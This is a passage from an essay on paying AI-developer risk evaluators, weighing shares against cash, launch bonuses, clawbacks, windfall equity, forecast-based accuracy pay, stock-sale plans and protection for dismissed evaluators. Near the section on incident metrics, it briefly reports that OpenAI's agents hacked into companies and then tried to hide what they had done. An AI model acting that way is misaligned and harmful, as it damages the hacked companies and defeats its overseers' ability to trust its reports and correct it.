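Researchers could send the same anonymous test results to evaluators at several developers and to outside evaluators who own no shares in any of them. They could tell each employee, at random, that the model came from their own company or from a competitor, then ask all participants how likely it was to be dangerous. If employees rated a model as safer when they thought it was their company's, that would suggest bias, but the cause could be loyalty rather than shares. To separate the two, the researchers would also need employees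 who own no shares in their own company, and most developers have few of them.

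## Designing pay for AI staff who make safety decisions

Developers have to choose how to pay evaluators without waiting for such a study. One simple reform would be to replace evaluators' shares with cash of equal value, an idea that people worried about AI safety have debated online since 2024. A developer's share price would probably fall if it stopped building or releasing models, so almost everyone whose job is to warn of dangers could lose money by giving a warning. Paying them in cash would remove that loss.

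The loss is largest for the most important decisions. The evaluator with $2 million in shares might lose $20,000 from a short delay, but she loses $1 million if she persuades the company to stop training its most powerful models and the share price halves. Supporters of cash argue that shares could sway her even if she wouldn't knowingly endanger anyone for that sum, because nobody can yet measure these risks well and even honorable people can explain away an ambiguous danger.

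### Credibility and colleagues' trust

The main objection to cash is that a warning is more convincing when the person who gives it loses money by it. Suppose 10 of every 100 models are dangerous. An evaluator paid in cash loses nothing by a false alarm, so she might warn about all 10 and also about 18 safe ones, and 36% of her warnings would be right. If she held shares, she might keep quiet in doubtful cases and warn about 7 dangerous models and 4 safe ones. Executives would have more reason to believe her, because 64% of her warnings would be right, but 3 dangerous models would get no warning.

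The choice therefore depends on whether evaluators who stay silent are a bigger problem than executives who ignore them. Supporters of cash reply that a well-run company decides in advance what to do at each level of risk, so it doesn't need to judge a warning by what it cost the evaluator. This is hard to do, and we can't assume that today's developers do it. Still, the person who set out the objection to cash most fully thought that developers should pay evaluators in cash.

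Owning shares in the company probably makes an evaluator's warnings less credible to outsiders. Some people already suspect that developers talk about extinction to advertise how powerful their products are, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a warning helps or hurts the share price. Colleagues can tell more easily, and they may listen to an evaluator who stands to lose money alongside them.

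Colleagues may also accept an expensive delay more readily from someone they regard as one of their own, but the same loyalty could make that person reluctant to recommend it. Anthropic is now trying an arrangement that may show how much shared ownership matters. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that in October 2026 the company gave desks to six people from METR, along with roughly the same access as its own risk evaluators have. Under Anthropic's criteria, such evaluators cannot own its shares, yet the company encourages staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague. If staff do, the fear that separate pay destroys trust will look exaggerated.

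### What cash would cost

According to one estimate from the online debate, a mid-level engineer or researcher at a large AI developer earns $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. Replacing that equity with cash would cost roughly $600,000 a year per employee, or $600 million for 1,000 employees. But only a small fraction of staff evaluate risks, and replacing the equity of 50 evaluators would cost about $30 million a year.

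The cost could now be higher. At OpenAI's 2025 average of $1.5 million in stock-based pay per employee, 50 evaluators would cost $75 million a year. International Business Times UK reports that at the end of June 2026 Anthropic still had $23.7 billion of expense to record for restricted stock units, over an average of about 2.1 years. Dividing the $23.7 billion by Anthropic's 5,300 employees and then by 2.1 gives very roughly $2 million per employee per year, or a little over $100 million a year for 50 evaluators.

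Anthropic could afford this. It held $112.4 billion in cash and equivalents and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June, according to thezvi's newsletter article *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The net cost would be smaller than the cash bill, because the company would issue fewer shares and so dilute its other shareholders less. A start-up with little cash would find the change harder.

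Evaluators may not want to switch from shares to cash, however. Someone who took $600,000 in cash instead of Anthropic shares at the April 2026 price of $25.91 would have given up shares worth about $1.9 million by the November listing. Recruits who expect more such gains will ask for a premium or choose another job. A developer can pay some premium, but promising to match the share price would bring back the conflict of interest.

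A developer would also have to decide who counts as an evaluator. The people who run the tests clearly do, but engineers choose which odd behaviour to report, and executives, who often own the most shares, decide how to respond. A workable rule would cover anyone who signs a risk assessment or can change it before it reaches the decision-maker.

Any such boundary makes it expensive to change jobs. A researcher who trains models may refuse to spend a year in evaluation if she has to give up new shares, leaving the evaluators without her knowledge of the models. Regardless of how much it pays them, a company should still know who makes its safety decisions.

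### An employee who accepted the shares

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) described his move from a grant-making organisation to Anthropic, where he would help design the character of its model, Claude. He put the chance that AI would destroy humanity's entire future at 10% or more. He also acknowledged that holding equity or relying on a high salary could distort his views, and he planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave the company or see its shares lose value.

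A reader asked why he felt comfortable taking any equity. He replied that the conflict of interest was real, but the sum was too large to turn down casually. He could give some of it away, and he also valued security, freedom to choose his work and the ability to help his family. He decided to accept the shares for now, keep reviewing the decision and perhaps give them up later. The weakness of this plan is that he will have a financial interest in keeping the shares whenever he reviews the decision.

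Carlsmith also distinguished between replacing safety staff's equity with cash of equal value and expecting them to refuse equity and earn much less than colleagues who make models more capable. Both would remove the conflict, but the pay cut would push researchers who care about money as well as safety towards other work.

Another Anthropic employee said that equity had almost no effect on their decisions. They could not recall thinking about it when arguing for something that would cost the company money. They had pledged half their shares to charity, and colleagues held far larger sums that would go to similar causes, so the employee would want Anthropic to prosper even if they owned no shares. They thought that friends, colleagues and the choice of city distorted people's judgement far more than equity did.

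The first point is weak, because people often underestimate their own bias, as the advisers in the company-sale experiment did. The point about friends and colleagues is stronger, since those advisers were biased even on a flat fee. Paying an evaluator in cash would probably leave much of her attachment to her company intact. That is a reason to expect less from cash, but it doesn't justify keeping the shares, because a company can change a pay scheme much more easily than it can change its employees' friendships.

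Staff can also commit themselves in advance. One Anthropic employee wrote down before joining what would make them resign, and resolved not to count pay or pledged donations as a reason to stay or keep quiet. Such a list is free, but vague conditions make it easier to find excuses for staying. The employee's list included a "severe or willful violation" of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, and a critic asked why the company's later rewriting of that policy had not counted as one.

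### Bonuses and appraisals

Cash also creates a conflict of interest if it depends on the wrong result. A $50,000 bonus for releasing a model on schedule would give an evaluator a stronger reason to oppose a delay than a $20,000 fall in the value of her shares. Developers should therefore exclude evaluators from bonuses based on launch dates, revenue or savings. The best evidence for this comes from the Indian loan officers, who rated applicants as safer when the officers earned money for every approval.

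Without a bonus, an evaluator has less reason to finish promptly. A written test plan with an agreed end date could replace the bonus, as long as she can extend the plan without the product team's permission after a surprising result.

A manager can still reward speed indirectly, for example by marking down a slow evaluator for poor "collaboration". People outside the product teams should therefore decide evaluators' appraisals, promotions and dismissals, as the EU's rules for bank risk managers and the Gujarat audit reform both suggest. One suggestion goes further and would have Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust employ a member of the alignment science team, who would own no shares, report to the trustees and be protected from dismissal by the company.

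A distant appraiser who rarely sees an evaluator at work may not be able to tell careful testing from slow testing. A small evaluation department also has few senior jobs, so an ambitious evaluator may still try to impress the product managers who could hire her next.

Outside evaluators face these pressures too. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture directly to evaluate its safety practices, although the two companies already run a joint business group. Even an Accenture consultant on a flat salary might worry that the firm would lose other work if the findings were harsh. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that outside evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer.

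METR is more independent. It says it takes no money from the developers it evaluates or their employees, and it raised $71 million in donations in six months, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*. But it relies on developers for access to their models. Critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, have also questioned its links to people and investors connected with Anthropic.

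### Shares that evaluators already own

Paying the evaluator in cash from now on does not reduce the $2 million in shares she already holds. Allowing her to sell them may not be enough either. SightsIn Plus (2026) reported that when Anthropic staff were allowed to sell shares that spring, some investors could spend only a fraction of the money they had set aside because employees did not want to sell. A developer that wants its evaluators to diversify would probably have to make selling a condition of the job.

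At Anthropic, the evaluator would have to sell the last $1.1 million of her shares through a preset plan. Mint's *Anthropic may require all employees to follow preset stock sale plans* explains that most public companies let staff sell only in windows after earnings reports, while preset plans can also allow sales at other times. But staff must set up their plans during a five-day window around the quarterly results, and a wealth adviser quoted by Mint says they cannot change a plan in response to a headline.

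That inflexibility keeps her from selling just before she reports bad news, but a badly designed plan would tempt her to delay the report. If she is due to sell all $1.1 million of her shares next week, and her findings would cut the price by 10%, reporting them today would cost her $110,000. If the plan instead sells about $42,000 of shares a week for six months, waiting a week would save her only about $4,200. The plan should also have no minimum price, because a fall in the price could then halt the sales and leave her holding the shares.

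An independent trustee could sell the employee's shares for her. A trust that kept the shares would achieve little, because she would know what was in it. She should put the proceeds into a broad fund and avoid competitors' shares, which might rise if her company delayed a model. The drawbacks of compulsory selling are that she may owe tax sooner than she would like and will miss any later rise in the share price.

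Pledging the shares to charity is a weaker remedy. An Anthropic employee who helps colleagues plan their donations says the company matches relatively early employees' donations three to one, on up to half of their equity. Suppose the evaluator pledges $1 million of her $2 million in shares and the company's contribution is also in shares. A 1% fall in the price then costs her $10,000 and her chosen charities $40,000. If she cares about those charities, she may want the price to rise even more than before. According to thezvi, Anthropic also gives employees special voting shares almost entirely in proportion to what they have pledged. A pledge can therefore increase her influence over the company.

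### Payments that depend on how things turn out

Deferral and clawback may only weakly deter decisions that risk a rare disaster, though they seem to suit a job in which mistakes may take years to emerge. Suppose a developer holds back $400,000 of the evaluator's pay for four years, and will keep it if a model she wrongly approved causes a disaster. If the chance of that is 1% a year, she has about a 4% chance of losing the money, which is an expected loss of about $16,000. After the worst kind of disaster, the company might no longer exist to pay her, and the money might be useless to her anyway.

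Blame would also be hard to assign, because developers may release many models in four years, and a disaster could come from a later one that the approved model helped to build. A clawback makes more sense for invented or hidden test results, which a colleague may discover within months by reading the logs. Holding back a modest sum for two years could deter that. A third party should hold the money in cash, and the employee should receive it even if she resigns, so that the company doesn't gain a new way to keep her quiet.

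Participants in the online debate have also suggested "windfall equity", which would pay out only if AI ends up safely making the world much better. Its effect depends on whether the employee's own company has to build that AI. Suppose the equity pays the evaluator $1 million if her company builds such AI first. She thinks the company has a 30% chance of being first, and a 90% chance of a good outcome if it is, so her equity is worth $270,000. A delay that raised the chance of a good outcome to 91% but lowered the chance of being first to 27% would reduce that value to about $246,000, so she would have a reason to oppose the delay. If the equity paid out no matter which company built the AI, and the delay raised the overall chance of a good outcome from 90% to 91%, her equity would gain $10,000 in value.

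The second version is better, but someone would still have to decide, perhaps decades later, what counts as a good outcome, and find the money to pay. The long wait would also weaken the reward, as a much shorter wait did for the loan officers. There is no evidence yet that windfall equity would change anyone's judgement.

### Rewards for accuracy

A developer could pay an evaluator more when a second evaluator, who has not seen her results, repeats some of her tests and gets similar ones. This worked for the Gujarat auditors as part of a larger reform, but a model's performance is harder to measure than smoke from a chimney. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very hard to ensure that results mean much outside the test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that results vary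 for more reasons as evaluators move from single models to systems of several agents.

Honest evaluators can get different results by chance. If a model succeeds in 45% of attempts at a type of hacking task, and two evaluators each watch 100 separate attempts, their results will typically differ by about 7 percentage points, and by more than 14 points about one time in twenty. Penalising evaluators for gaps smaller than 14 points would mostly punish bad luck. With 400 attempts each, the typical gap falls to 3.5 points.

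Agreement also does not prove that either evaluator tried hard enough, because both may have stopped testing when more work would have raised the figure. The second evaluator should therefore try to beat the first result as well as repeat it. If she gets a much higher figure with the same time and tools, the first evaluator should lose some accuracy pay.

Developers could also pay for good forecasts. An evaluator might state the probability p that users will get round a model's safeguards within three months. She then receives

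B × (1 − (p − o)²)

where B is the maximum payment and o is 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. If she privately believes the probability is q, stating p instead costs her B × (p − q)² on average, so she earns most by being honest. With B at $20,000, an evaluator who believes the probability is 30% but says 10% loses $800 on average. That is far less than a 1% fall in the share price would cost her, so accuracy pay works best after she has sold her shares.

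The formula is almost useless for rare disasters. An evaluator who believes the risk is 1 in 1,000 but reports 1 in 10,000 loses less than two cents on average. Some participants in the cash debate considered a more extreme scheme that would pay evaluators nothing until events proved them right, then award a huge prize. Only people with other income could take such a job, and that income might create its own conflicts of interest. If the company acted on a warning, people might never learn whether the warning had been right.

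Embedded outside teams could do some of the repeat testing. METR can publish its conclusions about Anthropic without the company's approval. According to Clubic, Anthropic can remove only narrow categories of information agreed in advance, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the company has removed too much.

thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four assessors on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working at OpenAI for four months. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, but it cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. These terms make it harder to hide a bad result, but Apollo could still struggle to report a problem it learns of only from a worried employee.

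Developers should not reward anyone for having few incidents, because that would encourage engineers to treat incidents as ordinary bugs. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents tried to hide what they had done after hacking into companies in the summer of 2026. Incidents can therefore be hard to find even when staff have no reason to overlook them.

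The evidence for this rule comes from injury bonuses in other industries. Managers who want a metric could instead track the share of serious incidents that staff report before outsiders notice them. Staff could inflate this share by logging trivial problems as serious, so someone independent would have to decide which incidents are serious.

### Protection for those who speak or leave

An evaluator also needs to know that she will keep the pay she has earned. When OpenAI withdrew its threat to leavers' vested equity in 2024, it still held former employees to a promise not to criticise it if the promise was mutual, according to Portfolio's *Visszavonta vitatott kilépési záradékát az OpenAI* (2024). Sam Altman said that he had not known about the threat and should have, as The Hindu's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman apologises for employee exit conditions* reported. If so, leaders' good intentions are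 not enough to protect staff. Employment contracts should state that the company cannot cancel or reduce vested pay because someone leaves, criticises it or refuses to sign an exit agreement.

Such a clause would not protect the evaluator's job. Even if she were paid in cash, she could end up in a dispute like the one between OpenAI and Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers it dismissed. Balesni wrote that the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. KJZZ reports that he denies sharing intellectual property, while OpenAI stands by its account.

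A developer could promise six months' pay to any evaluator it dismisses within a year after she files a formal safety objection, unless an independent panel finds serious misconduct. The panel would need access to confidential evidence to resolve a dispute like the one at OpenAI. Some poor performers would object just to gain the protection, and research on whistleblowers gives only mixed evidence that protection leads more people to speak up.

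### A package for one evaluator

The EU's code of practice calls for incentives that encourage unbiased assessment but does not specify what to pay. Suppose a developer normally offers an evaluator $360,000 in salary and $600,000 in new shares each year. She already has $2 million in vested shares and $1 million in unvested ones. The table lists terms that a redesigned package could include. Evidence counts as direct if a study tested much the same measure on working professionals in any industry.

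| Term | Amount or rule | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cash | $920,000 a year, including $560,000 in place of new shares | Argument, with some analogy to stock options and silence about fraud |
| Accuracy pay | Up to $40,000 a year for repeatable tests and short-term forecasts | Direct evidence for repeat tests, from a reform that changed several things at once; argument for forecasts |
| Launch, revenue and savings bonuses | None | Direct evidence from loan officers |
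| Reward for few incidents | None | Analogy with injury bonuses |
| Appraisal and promotion | Head of evaluation and an outside panel; product managers may correct facts only | Analogy with banks and pollution auditors |
| Vested shares | Sells 45% in the two permitted rounds, then the rest weekly over six months | Argument |
| Unvested shares | Become cash at today's price, due on the original dates | Argument |
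| Deferral | $60,000 of each year's fixed cash, held for two years and lost only for falsified or hidden results | Argument; the loan officers' experiment suggests keeping the sum small |
| Dismissal after a safety objection | Six months' fixed pay ($460,000) and all converted shares, unless a panel finds serious misconduct | Argument, prompted by events at OpenAI |
| Windfall equity | None | Argument against relying on it |

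None of this evidence comes from AI developers. The total is at most $960,000 a year, the same as before. For 50 evaluators, the developer would replace $30 million of shares a year with cash. If each evaluator had $1 million in unvested shares, the developer would pay another $50 million, spread over the original vesting dates. Repeating a fifth of the tests would add roughly a fifth to the cost of testing.

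Under the old terms, a delay that cut the share price by 1% would cost the evaluator $30,000 on her vested and unvested shares. A 3% chance of being dismissed for insisting on the delay would cost her another $30,000 in unvested shares on average. Under the new terms, a fall in the share price no longer costs her anything once she has sold her shares, which might take until the autumn of 2027 under Anthropic's selling rules. The loss of unvested shares from dismissal disappears if the panel clears her, and she loses no income if she finds a similar job within six months. She may still want to please her colleagues or believe too readily in the company's work.

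A developer could test how the package affects judgement by introducing it in stages. It could choose 25 of its 50 evaluators at random to switch a year before the others, then ask everyone to judge the same set of anonymous test results once the first group had sold its shares. With one judgement from each person, the comparison would reliably detect only a large difference, about 0.8 standard deviations. Asking each evaluator to judge dozens of results would help by averaging out some of the noise in individual answers.
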